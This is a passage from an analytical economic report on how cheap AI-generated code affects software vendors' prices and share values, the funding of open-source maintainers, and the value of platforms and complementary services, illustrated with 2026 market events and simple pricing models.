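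A longer series from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, which combines the two kinds of software, rose by 8.5 per cent between May 2022 and February 2026. By the end of that period it was 6 per cent below its October 2025 peak, but it had fallen by a similar amount in early 2025 and recovered. If cheap code is already lowering prices, the effect is too small to distinguish from these ordinary swings.

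Price indexes would not show some of the pressure on vendors. When a customer cuts its seats from 200 to 150, the vendor loses a quarter of its revenue from that customer while the price of a seat stays the same. A customer that replaces a product with its own tool does not lower the product's price either.

The evidence on renewals predates the wide use of coding agents, so it shows how strong vendors' position was beforehand. TechTarget's *Gartner tech spending forecast tempered by price hikes* (2025) reports figures from Vertice, a company that helps customers reduce their software bills. Vertice found that nearly 75 per cent of subscription vendors raised prices in 2022 and 2023, 55 per cent in 2024 and 58 per cent in January 2025. In SiliconANGLE's *Gartner sees 10% IT spending jump in 2025* (2025), John-David Lovelock, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said buyers had set aside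 little for price rises between 2016 and 2020 because they could usually negotiate them away. He attributed the increases since 2022 to vendors' rising costs for skilled staff and operations.

### The claim that most spending growth is inflation

According to a widely repeated claim, higher prices for existing products account for about 9 percentage points of the growth in software spending in 2026. *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox*, for example, gives the figure as 9 points out of 14.7.

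At the end of 2024, Gartner surveyed 200 chief information officers, who expected the cost of IT products and services to rise by 8.9 per cent on average. Gartner (2025) concluded that price rises would absorb some or all of the growth in IT budgets in 2025. SaaStr, a website for people who run subscription software companies, later used the survey figure for a different purpose. It subtracted roughly 9 percentage points from Gartner's forecast of 15.2 per cent growth in software spending in 2026, and concluded that only about 6 points of that growth were new spending.

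That calculation applies an expectation for 2025 to 2026, and a figure for all IT, including computers and cloud services, to software alone. In early 2026 SaaStr (2026) restated the claim as 9 per cent of the IT budget, which is a different quantity. The choice of number matters because, if spending grows by 15.2 per cent, customers buy about 6 per cent more software when prices rise by 8.9 per cent, but 13 per cent more when prices rise by 2 per cent.

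According to Gartner, Lovelock said in October 2025 that "the cost of software is going up" because vendors had added generative AI features to products customers already owned. But neither Gartner's survey nor its forecast shows how much of the 2026 growth comes from inflation.

Total software spending has not fallen. Gartner's July forecast shows growth of 13.9 per cent in 2025 (Gartner, 2026). Its October 2026 forecast puts spending at $1.46 trillion for the year, up 15.2 per cent, and growth at 14.6 per cent in 2027 (Gibson, 2026, *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027*). These totals include AI software, so they can rise quickly while an older vendor's sales slow.

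### Share prices from January to December 2026

On 12 January 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. On 30 January it released 11 free plug-ins that adapted the agent to jobs such as legal review, sales and financial analysis. On 3 February investors sold shares in companies that serve those professions. Shares in RELX and Wolters Kluwer, which sell legal information and software, fell by 14 and about 13 per cent, and shares in LegalZoom fell by almost 20 per cent, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the asset manager Schroders, told Reuters that AI tools threatened the practice of charging per user because businesses could manage with fewer staff.

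The S&P Software & Services Index, which tracks American software companies, fell 4 per cent that day, a loss of more than $285 billion. By 23 February it had fallen 25 per cent since Cowork appeared. A strategist at the investment bank Jefferies called the episode the "SaaSpocalypse". Share prices rose on 24 February, when Anthropic announced plug-ins that worked with products from Salesforce, Intuit, Docusign and others instead of bypassing them, but the gains did not make up for the earlier losses.

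The decline began before Cowork. IGV, a fund that tracks software shares, had peaked the previous September and was 32 per cent below that peak within a week of the plug-ins' release.

By August, pessimists had gone from predicting the death of software companies to predicting higher costs of winning customers, less power over prices and thinner margins, according to *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Steven Tian, 2026). The recovery in share prices was incomplete, with Salesforce's still about 20 per cent down on the year. Its bookings rebounded in the quarter to July, however, according to MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026).

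The later falls came after companies issued their own forecasts. ServiceNow, whose software runs internal services such as IT support, reported results on 28 October, and its shares dropped 19 per cent the next morning. Salesforce reported on 2 December, and its shares fell more than 10 per cent in after-hours trading. The table gives analysts' expectations in brackets.

| | ServiceNow | Salesforce |
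|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the latest quarter | $4.11bn ($4.09bn) | $11.63bn ($11.47bn) |
| Forecast for the next quarter | $4.25–4.26bn ($4.36bn) | $12.14–12.29bn ($12.34bn) |
| Forecast growth in contracted revenue | 18.5%, down from 21% | 9% (11%) |

Contracted revenue here means sales that customers have agreed to and the company expects to record within a year. ServiceNow's finance chief said growth would slow partly because some customers had renewed early. Moadel (2026), in *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target*, adds that ServiceNow raised its target for annual AI contracts from $1.5 billion to $1.7 billion, about a tenth of its yearly sales. Shares in other software companies also fell that morning, Salesforce by 6 per cent and Workday by 5 per cent.

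Salesforce's revenue grew by 13 per cent, but it forecast growth of only 8 to 10 per cent for the next quarter. An acquisition explains much of the apparent slowdown. Informatica, a data company that Salesforce bought in November 2025, supplied $470 million of the latest quarter's revenue, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Without it, growth would have been between 8 and 9 per cent. Informatica will add less to the next quarter's growth rate, because it already contributed to sales for most of the same quarter a year earlier.

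Analysts had expected more, even though they knew about Informatica. Salesforce's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, also fell by 33 per cent to about $1.5 billion, short of the $1.94 billion analysts had forecast. By 4 December the shares were down nearly 28 per cent for the year, according to *Salesforce Beat Earnings but Is Down 10% and Nearly 28% This Year* (Jadeja, 2026).

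### Why shares can fall while sales grow

A company is worth the cash it will produce in future, with later cash counting for less. If next year's cash flow is C, it grows at a constant rate g for ever, and investors require a return of r, then

value = C / (r − g)

Suppose a company will produce $100 million in cash flow next year and r is 10 per cent. If investors expect growth of 4 per cent, it is worth 100/0.06, or $1,667 million. If they lower their expectation to 1 per cent, it is worth 100/0.09, or $1,111 million, a third less. Even if booming sales raise next year's cash flow to $113 million, the company is worth $1,256 million at the lower growth rate, still 25 per cent less than at the start.

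Near-term results matter little to a software company's valuation because most of its value comes from cash it will earn later. With growth of 4 per cent, the first five years of cash account for only about a quarter of the total value. Investors could therefore worry about the other three-quarters even if a vendor reported excellent sales for all five years.

By the same formula, the index would fall 25 per cent, as it did in January and February, if investors cut their forecast of long-run growth from 4 to 2 per cent. They could have done this while still expecting customers to keep buying software. Lower margins would also reduce valuations, since a company that generates 10 per cent less cash every year is worth 10 per cent less.

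### Whether investors overreacted

The February selling was indiscriminate. In four days, the plug-ins had taken no measurable revenue from anyone. *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* argues that investors treated systems of record, which are costly and risky to replace, much like programs whose main value is a convenient interface. It also cites automatic selling by funds that trade whole baskets of shares. Thomson Reuters shares fell by about 16 per cent on 3 February, although Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* judged that the new tool was more of a threat to the company's workflow software than to its large legal database.

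Investors changed their minds most clearly about security companies. Shares in these companies fell on 20 February, when Anthropic released a tool that finds and fixes weaknesses in code. An analyst at William Blair told MarketWatch that by November investors had come to see security software as a requirement for adopting AI and were paying more for each dollar of these companies' earnings.

Henriques and his co-authors think investors are wrong about Salesforce. They argue that agents need customer records, which Salesforce already holds, and that competition will hit the AI models instead. They cite Agentforce, Salesforce's own agent product, which went from $100 million to $1.5 billion in annual recurring revenue within 18 months. That growth is fast, but $1.5 billion is only about 3 per cent of the revenue Salesforce expects this year, so it is little evidence of whether agents can make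 up for a large loss of seats. Holding the data also does not guarantee that Salesforce can charge a high price for it if customers mostly reach it through another company's agent.

Vivek Arya of Bank of America argued more generally that investors' fears were contradictory. They were marking down the large cloud companies for fear that spending on AI would not pay off, and software companies for fear that AI would replace their products. But investors who are unsure which will happen can reasonably mark down both. If there is an even chance that software companies lose half their value to AI, and otherwise the cloud companies lose 40 per cent of theirs, software shares should fall by 25 per cent and cloud shares by 20 per cent. Both fears could also come true, if agents replaced a lot of software while competition kept the price of AI low.

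The main evidence that investors were right came after August. ServiceNow and Salesforce both forecast less revenue than analysts expected, and Salesforce's underlying growth of 8 to 9 per cent was well below the 15 per cent growth Gartner expects in software spending. Customers were evidently spending much of the new money elsewhere. But neither company attributed its forecast to lost seats or to customers building their own tools, and early renewals and exchange rates explain part of the shortfall.

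Other causes contributed too. In the formula, raising the required return from 10 to 11 per cent cuts the value of the company growing at 4 per cent by 14 per cent, so higher interest rates can lower software share prices even if the businesses don't change. Some Salesforce shareholders may have disliked its new debt and the three companies it bought or agreed to buy in 2026 for about $12 billion in total. In November investors were worried about how AI companies would finance their data centres and about turmoil at the chip maker Nvidia, whose chief executive had resigned and then returned.

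On the worst days, software shares fell by more than general market trouble could explain. On 29 October the IGV software fund fell by 5 per cent, while a fund tracking the 500 largest American companies fell by 0.5 per cent. ServiceNow's forecast had given investors a reason to sell that did not depend on guessing what a new AI product might do.

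## What happens to open-source software and shared technical knowledge

Software vendors, their new rivals and customers who build their own tools all save money by using open-source code. Many of its maintainers get their income or reputation through contact with users. A coding agent can choose a package, read its documentation and work around its faults without the user visiting the project. This contact has already collapsed in some places, but there is little evidence so far that the code is getting worse.

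### How maintainers are repaid

Suppose 5,000 companies need a package for handling dates and time zones, which takes 200 hours to write at $100 an hour. If each company wrote its own, they would spend $100 million in total. If one developer writes it for $20,000 and shares it, and each company spends two hours installing it, the total is about $1 million. But the developer may then spend five hours a week answering questions and fixing bugs, work worth about $25,000 a year that none of the companies has to pay for.

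Maintainers benefit indirectly from their work. A well-known package can lead to a better job. Users report bugs and suggest fixes, and a few become regular contributors. Some users hire the maintainer as a consultant or buy a paid version with extra features. Companies also let their own staff work on packages they depend on. This staff labour makes up most of the $7.7 billion a year that organisations contribute to open source, according to a 2024 survey cited in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026).

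Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for styling web pages, shows how funding for open-source software can fail. The company behind it sold website templates, which customers found only through the toolkit's documentation. In January 2026, Willison (2026) quoted the company's founder, Adam Wathan, as saying that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40 per cent since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80 per cent, although more people than ever were using Tailwind. According to The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning*, Wathan laid off three of the company's four engineers and blamed AI.

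The drop in visits probably explains only part of the lost revenue. If visits and revenue fell over roughly the same period, revenue per visit also dropped by two-thirds. This may be because people who can ask an agent to design a page have less need for a template.

### A model of lost contact

Koren and colleagues model what happens when many maintainers are in Tailwind's position. A developer first pays to write a package without knowing how good it will be. Most projects attract nobody. Of about 125 million on GitHub, only about 10 million have ever received a star, which is a user's bookmark. Once the developer sees how good the package is, they share it only if it will attract enough users to cover the extra cost of documenting and maintaining it. New developers keep starting projects until the average project only just repays the cost of writing it.

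Existing packages make new ones cheaper to write. The cost of developing a package is

Φ = κ^(1−β) × (q·u·n^(1/σ))^(−β)

- κ is the cost of labour.
- β is the weight of existing software in making new software, which Koren and colleagues set at one-third.
- q is the average quality of shared packages, and n is how many there are.
- u is how much people get out of a package of a given quality. It equals 1 without AI.
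- σ measures how easily one package can replace another. When it is low, a wide choice of packages matters more.

AI raises a package's usefulness, u, which equals 1 without AI. If v is the share of use that goes through AI, then u = (1 − v)^(−1/θ), where θ measures how readily people switch between using a package directly and using it through an agent. Koren and colleagues take v = 0.7 and θ = 3 as an example. With these values, AI makes each package about 49 per cent more useful and lowers the cost of developing a new one by about 12 per cent.

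AI also removes contact between users and maintainers. If maintainers earn money only from people who use their package directly, the reward per user falls by 70 per cent. The table shows the resulting values from the model's formulas. The last column shows a case that Koren and colleagues do not calculate, in which agents also cut the cost of sharing and upkeep by 70 per cent.

| Change from a world without AI | Only developers use AI | Users rely on AI too | Users rely on AI, and upkeep is 70% cheaper |
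|---|---|---|---|
| Projects started | +16% | −74% | −70% |
| Packages shared | 0% | −70% | 0% |
| Average quality | +5% | −5% | −33% |
| Value to users | +5% | −36% | 0% |

In the model, when only developers use AI, they start more projects and share the best of them. Once users also rely on AI, developers share fewer packages because the loss of contact with users outweighs the gain in productivity. Cheaper coding alone would not reverse this decline, because additional projects only compete for the same users. The number of shared packages depends on the reward per user and the cost of sharing. Cheaper upkeep would therefore bring the number back up, although developers would then share weaker projects.

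### How much depends on the assumptions

Users lose out in the model only if θ is greater than σ, meaning that people switch to an agent more readily than to a different package. If so, even a slightly better agent can draw many users away from direct contact with maintainers, who lose far more than users gain. Koren and colleagues consider a higher θ plausible because an agent gives access to the same package. But they take their value for σ, 1.5, from a study of video games and console sales, and their value for θ from experiments with early coding assistants.

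Koren and colleagues calculate that if the reward per user fell by more than 11 per cent, developers would start fewer projects than they did without AI. If maintainers earned nothing from people who use their packages through AI, they would need 84 per cent of their income from sources that don't depend on contact with users, such as grants or company contracts.

That standard is strict, because users can be better off with fewer packages if each is more useful. By the same formulas, users would be worse off only after the reward had fallen by about 45 per cent. Maintainers would then need only about 35 per cent of their income from sources that don't depend on contact.

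The model also holds the number of users constant. If agents tripled the use of a package and 70 per cent of that use went through AI, direct use would fall by only 10 per cent. Tailwind's experience suggests that growth in use can fall far short of making up for lost contact with users.

### The decline of Stack Overflow

The loss of contact is clearest on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer each other's questions in public. Malo and colleagues report that new questions fell from about 113,000 a month in 2022 to 986 in September 2026. The site's busiest month was March 2014, with 207,169 questions, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026).

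The number of questions on Stack Overflow began falling well before ChatGPT. It fell by 37 per cent between 2017 and 2022, or about 9 per cent a year. At that rate there would still have been about 78,000 questions a month in 2026, so the earlier trend explains only a small part of the later collapse. In a 2024 study cited by Koren and colleagues, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with similar sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and found that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow by about 25 per cent within six months.

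Some of the lost questions would have added little, because many beginners ask things that others have already answered. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), a Stack Overflow executive said that 64 per cent of respondents to the company's survey visited less often for simple questions, and that developers reported asking more advanced ones. The company now sells knowledge tools to businesses and is testing an exchange where agents can share solutions.

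Losing experts would matter more. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

A public answer can help thousands of people, and AI companies can train models on it. When an agent solves a problem in a private session, the next person's agent has to solve it again. That may take very little work if the agent can find the answer in a package's source code. It is more of a problem when the answer comes from experience, such as how a cloud service behaves under heavy load.

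### The load of AI-written contributions

Maintainers have lost useful contact while receiving more submissions they don't want. Afroz, Miller and colleagues studied 294 popular projects in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026). In 2025 these projects received 6.8 per cent more pull requests than the trend of the previous two years predicted, or about 520 more a week in total. The share of one-time contributors' pull requests that maintainers accepted was 18 per cent below its expected level. The study had no comparison group, so other changes in 2025 could have contributed.

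Regular contributors also opened 12 per cent fewer issues (reports of faults and requests for features) than expected. This drop is consistent with lost contact, if agents work around faults and nobody reports them. But the evidence is weak, because the same method also showed a change in issues at the start of 2024, when the researchers expected none.

The worst cases are concentrated in a few projects. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. They found 1,786, with the monthly count rising from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July. Only 76 projects had any, and two had 42 per cent of the total. The true number is probably higher, since many maintainers close bad submissions without marking them.

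A few bad submissions can still take up a lot of time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws. They ended the scheme in January 2026, after AI-written submissions reduced the share of valid reports from about one in six to between one in 20 and one in 30.

Projects can protect themselves by accepting fewer contributions from strangers. Afroz and colleagues surveyed 229 open-source practitioners, and 71 per cent said they would be likely to close a submission without review if it had obvious warning signs. This saves time now, but some of the people turned away might have become maintainers. Some mentors also said that they used to learn from a newcomer's mistakes what the person had misunderstood, but that AI-written code hides this.

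### Other ways to pay for maintenance

In September 2026 the e-commerce company Shopify took over Tailwind's team. Wathan (2026), in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify*, explains that Shopify relies heavily on the toolkit, which has more than 110 million installs a week, and wants to keep it well maintained. Anthropic had bought Bun nine months earlier. This kind of funding does not depend on visits to documentation, but few packages are important enough to one company for it to buy them. The new owner may also put its own needs first.

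Public money can support packages that no company would buy. *Measuring the Invisible* (2026) estimates that projects supported by the Sovereign Tech Fund, a German public programme, made roughly 2.4 times as many commits as they would have otherwise. The estimate is imprecise, and there was no detectable increase in releases or contributors. Money seems to help existing maintainers do more, but it has not brought in newcomers to replace those projects used to recruit through contact with users.

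Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers, much as Spotify pays musicians. Agents already record which packages they install, so measuring use would be fairly easy. The difficulty is getting competing companies to agree to pay for something they can legally use for free. Paying per installation would also tempt maintainers to have agents install their packages unnecessarily.

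### Whether agents can do the maintenance

If agents made upkeep much cheaper, maintainers could manage with a smaller reward, as in the last column of the table. AI review has not clearly made it cheaper. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) examines projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer after its launch in February 2025. Reviews of people's pull requests became faster, but submissions rose so much that maintainers had more work overall. People later contributed less, while automated accounts kept submitting more pull requests, which took longer to merge. Most of those accounts followed fixed rules, so the study is weak evidence of how well current agents could maintain a project.

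Agents working alone still do very little of the work on the packages that other software depends on most. Nesbitt (2026) examined 5,682 GitHub projects behind these packages and found that the share of commits openly crediting AI rose from 0.5 per cent in August 2025 to 5.3 per cent in July 2026. Nearly all the increase came from people using AI as an assistant, while agents working alone made about 0.4 per cent of commits in both months. Many developers don't disclose their use of AI, so the true shares are higher.

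New projects may rely more heavily on agents and have fewer human contributors. In a small sample of open-source alternatives to commercial products, Malo and colleagues found a median of 4 contributors for newer projects and 167 for those that began before ChatGPT. Older projects have had years to attract contributors, and much of the gap may close as the newer ones age. Four people with good agents might do the work of a much larger team, but the project would struggle if two of them left.

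### How to tell whether shared code is deteriorating

The number of new packages has risen sharply (see "Why more code has not meant as much more finished software"), whereas Koren and colleagues' model predicts a long-run fall. The rise is weak evidence against the model, because many new packages are tiny and may never have users, and maintainers who lose their income may take years to quit. Commits and downloads are also poor measures of the health of shared code, since agents can increase both while a package's bugs go unfixed.

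It would be more worrying if maintainers of widely used packages took longer to fix security flaws, more of these packages had no maintainer, or fewer newcomers became regular contributors. A fall in the number of new packages that other projects adopt and still use two years later would also support the model.

Any of these could have other causes. The best test would compare packages whose maintainers earn their living from website visits and consulting with similar packages funded by companies or governments. If lost contact with users is the problem, the packages without that funding should deteriorate first, even as agents install both kinds more often. If both deteriorate equally, the load of AI-written contributions would be a more likely cause, and paying maintainers based on usage would not be enough to fix it.

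## Why cheap software can raise the value of platforms and services

Cheap software makes a platform or service more valuable only if customers need it alongside the software and it stays hard to copy. A platform here means something that applications need to run or to reach their users, such as an operating system or a cloud host. Tailwind's paid templates did not meet the second condition, since they were code too and therefore easy to copy.

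### Who profits when imitation is easy

Teece (1986) argued in *Profiting from technological innovation* that when a product is easy to imitate, the profit may go to the owners of complementary assets rather than to the inventor. These assets are the other things a firm needs to sell the product, such as factories, distributors and repair staff.

The best-known example in Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the paper, is the CAT scanner. The British company EMI invented it and began selling it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing, which EMI was poorly equipped to provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and could copy the scanner's main features. EMI lost its lead within six years and soon left the business.

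A firm that controls a specialised complementary asset in limited supply is in a strong position to earn high profits. Teece calls such an asset a bottleneck. If many suppliers offer the asset, as with a factory that can make any brand of running shoe, competition keeps its price down, and owning it is not enough to earn high profits.

Coding agents make many applications easier to imitate, so Teece's theory suggests that bottleneck owners should gain. Those owners may be the companies that sell the applications. As Malo and colleagues point out, a vendor with good distribution and service can survive even when others can copy its product.

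### Making the other product cheap

*Strategy Letter V* (Spolsky, 2002) describes how a company can deliberately use complements, the products its customers buy alongside its own, by encouraging competition among their suppliers.

Microsoft licensed its PC operating system to IBM but kept the right to license it to other manufacturers. Those manufacturers built nearly identical machines and competed on price, and each machine needed an operating system. In 2004, Intel and Microsoft made more than $15 billion in net profit, while the three largest PC makers made about $2.5 billion from PCs, according to *Cournot equilibrium in a model of hardware and software manufacturers interaction*.

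The strategy can also help competitors. Netscape gave away its web browser to increase demand for its server software, but the server business did poorly. Free browsers made web servers in general more useful, and customers could buy servers from other companies.

Clayton Christensen, a Harvard professor who studied how industries change, argued more broadly that when profits disappear at one stage of production, they usually reappear at a neighbouring one. O'Reilly (2004), in *Open Source Paradigm Shift*, quotes this as his "law of conservation of attractive profits". Windley's notes on a Christensen talk, *OSBC2004* (2004), give the reasoning. While a product is not good enough for its users, a company that designs all the parts together has an advantage. Once it is good enough, standard connections between the parts let specialists compete. The companies that assemble the parts then sell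 much the same product, and the makers of the most important parts earn the profits.

Christensen's law of conservation of attractive profits is a poor guide to which company will benefit. Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong* recounts his 2007 prediction that the iPhone, whose hardware and software Apple designed together, would not succeed. The word "conservation" is also misleading, because total profits can rise, fall or vanish when one part becomes cheap.

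### An example with one platform and one application

Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out the pricing of complements in 1838, using the example of copper and zinc, which together make brass. Varian explains the method, which works equally well for software.

Suppose that every buyer needs one application and one platform, and that neither costs anything to run. If the application's price is a and the platform's is p, buyers purchase 100 − a − p units of each. The platform's profit is

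p × (100 − a − p)

This is highest when p = (100 − a)/2. A sole seller of the application faces the same problem, so it sets a = (100 − p)/2. Both equations hold only when each price is 33.3. In the table, buyers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they do pay.

| | Application price | Platform price | Units sold | Application profit | Platform profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
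| One seller of each | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 1,111 | 556 |
| Free applications, one platform | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Free applications, competing platforms | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| One application, competing platforms | 50 | 0 | 50 | 2,500 | 0 | 1,250 |

When competition makes applications free, the platform raises its price by 50% and also sells 50% more units, so its profit more than doubles. Buyers gain too, because the total price falls from 66.7 to 50. Both can gain because two separate sellers each ignore the sales the other loses when they raise their own price, so their combined price is higher than the one that would maximize their combined profit.

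If several identical platforms compete, none can charge more than its cost, which is zero here, so buyers get the entire gain. The last row shows the reverse case, in which the application's seller profits because platforms have become cheap. In the theory, the profit goes to whichever side has less competition, whether it sells platforms or applications.

Cheaper coding helps the platform in this example only by bringing in competition among application sellers, since running costs were zero from the start. A sole seller of the application would keep charging 33.3 however little it had spent on development. The platform also gains much less if competition had already made applications cheap. With applications priced at 10, the platform would have charged 45 and earned 2,025, so free applications would raise its profit by only 23 per cent.

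The platform can also write the application itself and give it away, which would raise its profit by 1,389 before development costs. This would lose money if the application cost 2,000 to develop, but would be profitable if agents cut that to 200. Cheaper development therefore makes Spolsky's strategy profitable for more companies.

*Competing Complements* (Casadesus-Masanell, Nalebuff and Yoffie, 2007) extends Cournot's model to a monopolist, such as Microsoft, whose complement comes from two rivals of different quality, such as Intel and AMD. It shows that the monopolist may earn less when those suppliers compete than when it deals with only one.

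### What happened when Linux was free

Linux, an operating system that anyone can use and copy for free, is the closest precedent. In 2004 its largest distributor, Red Hat, had annual revenue of $126 million, while Microsoft had $32 billion. The comparison exaggerates the loss of software revenue, because Microsoft sold much more than operating systems. Still, O'Reilly reports that Linux was already earning server makers tens of billions of dollars, and that software revenue was tiny by comparison.

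Companies that ran services on Linux also benefited. Google had about 100,000 Linux servers, and its users ignored the operating system. Later, cloud companies built businesses renting out computers that run Linux and other free software. *Commoditizing Your Complements in the Cloud Era* (Rickard, 2021) describes this as the reverse of the PC era, when Microsoft wanted cheap hardware so that it could sell software. Cloud companies want software to be cheap because they sell computing. A rival cloud company can copy Linux for free, but it still needs data centres and staff to run them.

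Two other businesses built on free internet software had different results. Internet service providers sold access to the network and to email, and most earned low margins because many companies could do the same. Domain name registration brought in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and a government contract gave Network Solutions a near-monopoly on it. The maintainer of BIND, the free program behind the domain name system, relied on donations and consulting fees.

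Linux is a better precedent for shared code than for tools that customers build for themselves, because it gave hosting companies one widely used operating system to support. Thousands of private programs would also need computing power, but they might have little else in common, which would make it harder to sell services that suit them all.

### What cheap code cannot easily copy

**Networks of users.** An agent can copy a messaging program but not its users. *Disposable software* (Seth's Blog) argues that an organisation at the centre of a network can therefore ignore a competitor's new software. Varian explains that newcomers struggle because a network below a certain size is worth so little to each member that people leave, which makes it worth even less to those who remain.

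Some networks are easier for competitors to challenge. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) notes that agents can fill a new marketplace with digital goods and listings at almost no cost, and can make it easier for real buyers and sellers to move between marketplaces. Programmers can also sometimes connect a new product to an existing network. For example, the open-source program Samba lets Unix computers join Microsoft networks.

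**Proprietary data.** O'Reilly observed that someone with Google's source code still couldn't reproduce Google without collecting and continually updating a copy of the web. Catalini and colleagues expect general AI models to learn most of what they need from finished work such as contracts and reports, and think private records of mistakes and rejected work will keep their value longer. A company's log of why senior engineers blocked certain releases, for instance, shows what can go wrong there.

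Danco (2025), in *Scarcity and Abundance in 2025*, recalls that the most popular new AI products came from start-ups, although many people had expected big technology companies to win because they knew so much about their users. Users gave the new products the information each task required. A system of record is different because the data in it usually belongs to the customer, and the vendor benefits mainly from the difficulty of moving that data.

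**Trusted operation.** The founder of Drupal, a free program for running websites, argues in dri.es' *The software business after code scarcity* that running software reliably can be worth far more than building it. He has a stake in the argument because he also co-founded Acquia, which earns its money by helping large organisations run Drupal. He points out that even a program built for $1,000 could do $10 million of damage if it failed. If a specialist operator lowered the yearly chance of such a failure from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, its service would be worth $50,000 a year, or 50 times the cost of building the program.

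Cheap code does not give a new company a record of reliability. But agents can take over some of the monitoring and repair, and if many companies learn to run software dependably, competition will lower the price of that service, as it did for internet access.

**Legal responsibility.** An agent that writes an accounting program cannot compensate a customer for a wrong tax return. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell guaranteed results and charge for the risk they take on. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, launched an insured voice agent after simulated attacks were used to measure how it might fail. Companies that run agents can watch for problems as they develop, so they may be able to price the risk better than traditional insurers, who have the capital but not the data. Regulated industries offer more protection from newcomers, because a licence and a long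 record of compliance take years to acquire. In an unregulated market, several insurers could offer similar cover and compete away much of the profit.

**Distribution.** The number of new phone apps has surged without an increase in total use, which suggests that cheap code makes customers' attention scarcer. Teece quotes someone from the computer industry who made a similar point in 1986, when shops didn't have room for every computer and software maker's products.

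AI agents that shop for people could weaken this advantage. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that they may find and compare products more easily, which would increase competition. The effect on the platforms where people shop is less clear. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) presents a model in which a shopping assistant lowers the platform's profit and benefits consumers in some cases, but raises the platform's profit and harms consumers in others.

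Spolsky attributes IBM's spending on open-source software to its growing consulting business, which gained when customers paid less for programs. AI agents now do some consulting work. Catalini and colleagues expect average expertise to lose value because AI can replace it, and the best experts to become more valuable because their judgement can guide many agents at once. Employers may not keep much of that gain, since experts in high demand can ask for higher salaries.

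### If agents also make platforms easier to leave

The main objection is that agents weaken platforms as well as applications. Much of the cost of leaving a platform is the programming needed to convert data and rebuild connections to other systems, and agents are suited to such well-specified work.

Suppose a company would have to spend $300,000 to leave its platform, including $200,000 for technical work on data and connections and $100,000 for retraining and disruption. Spread over five years, that is $60,000 a year, so the platform can charge up to $60,000 a year more than an equally good rival. If agents make the technical work 90 per cent cheaper, the cost of leaving falls to $120,000 and the maximum premium to $24,000 a year.

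A smaller switching cost does not always lower the price. If, in the example with free applications, rival platforms are also free but all customers already use one established platform, that platform can charge up to the cost of switching. It would never choose to charge more than 50, so the price doesn't change if the switching cost falls but stays above 50.

| Switching cost per customer | Platform price | Units sold | Platform profit |
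|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 5 | 95 | 475 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A fall in the switching cost from 200 to 60 changes nothing, but a fall from 50 to 5 removes about four-fifths of the profit. Platforms that are very hard to leave could therefore seem unaffected for years, then quickly lose their power over prices.

Habits may also matter less. Spolsky kept using an old browser partly because he was used to one of its keyboard shortcuts. An agent that operates software for someone doesn't rely on such habits. But it can't persuade a customer's business partners to move to another network, and it can't export data that the platform won't release. A bank may also need its auditors' approval before it changes a core system, even if agents could do the technical work quickly.

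Platforms can also make leaving harder on purpose. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, conclude that dominant companies often earn more when their products don't work with those of rivals, and that firms probably choose incompatibility too often. Varian gives a simple formula from a book he wrote with Carl Shapiro, which shows when opening up pays:

value to the company = its share × total value of the industry

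A platform with 80 per cent of a $100 million industry has $80 million. If opening its data to rivals and their agents cut its share to 40 per cent but expanded the industry to $300 million, the platform would have $120 million. If the industry grew to only $150 million, the platform would have $60 million and would do better to stay closed.

Agents can create new switching costs too. Schieferdecker warns of "software production lock-in", in which an organisation adapts its data, staff skills and working methods to one company's AI models and tools. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) similarly argues that people who change personal assistants lose years of stored preferences, unless the law or common standards let them take that history with them. Established vendors now supply their own agents, which can make subscriptions harder to leave, according to IT Brew's *AI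 agents are making vendor switching messier*. A manager at the drug company Sanofi told IT Brew that these agents often work only within one vendor's platform.

In early 2025, customers could easily switch between coding agents. Danco reported that Amjad Masad, chief executive of the coding company Replit, thought this gave them nearly all of the value. Many organisations have since built their working methods around a particular agent, so switching may no longer be as easy. The example still shows that a product can be in great demand as a complement to cheap software while its sellers struggle to keep the gains.

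## Where the revenue has gone so far

A company's financial accounts support the platform argument only if they show that it earns more because its customers have more software, and that it keeps part of the increase after paying its own costs. Model providers have earned enormous revenue from coding agents but little profit, and much of the money has gone to the companies that supply their computing power. For other platforms and services, it is hard to separate the effect of cheap code from the general boom in AI spending.

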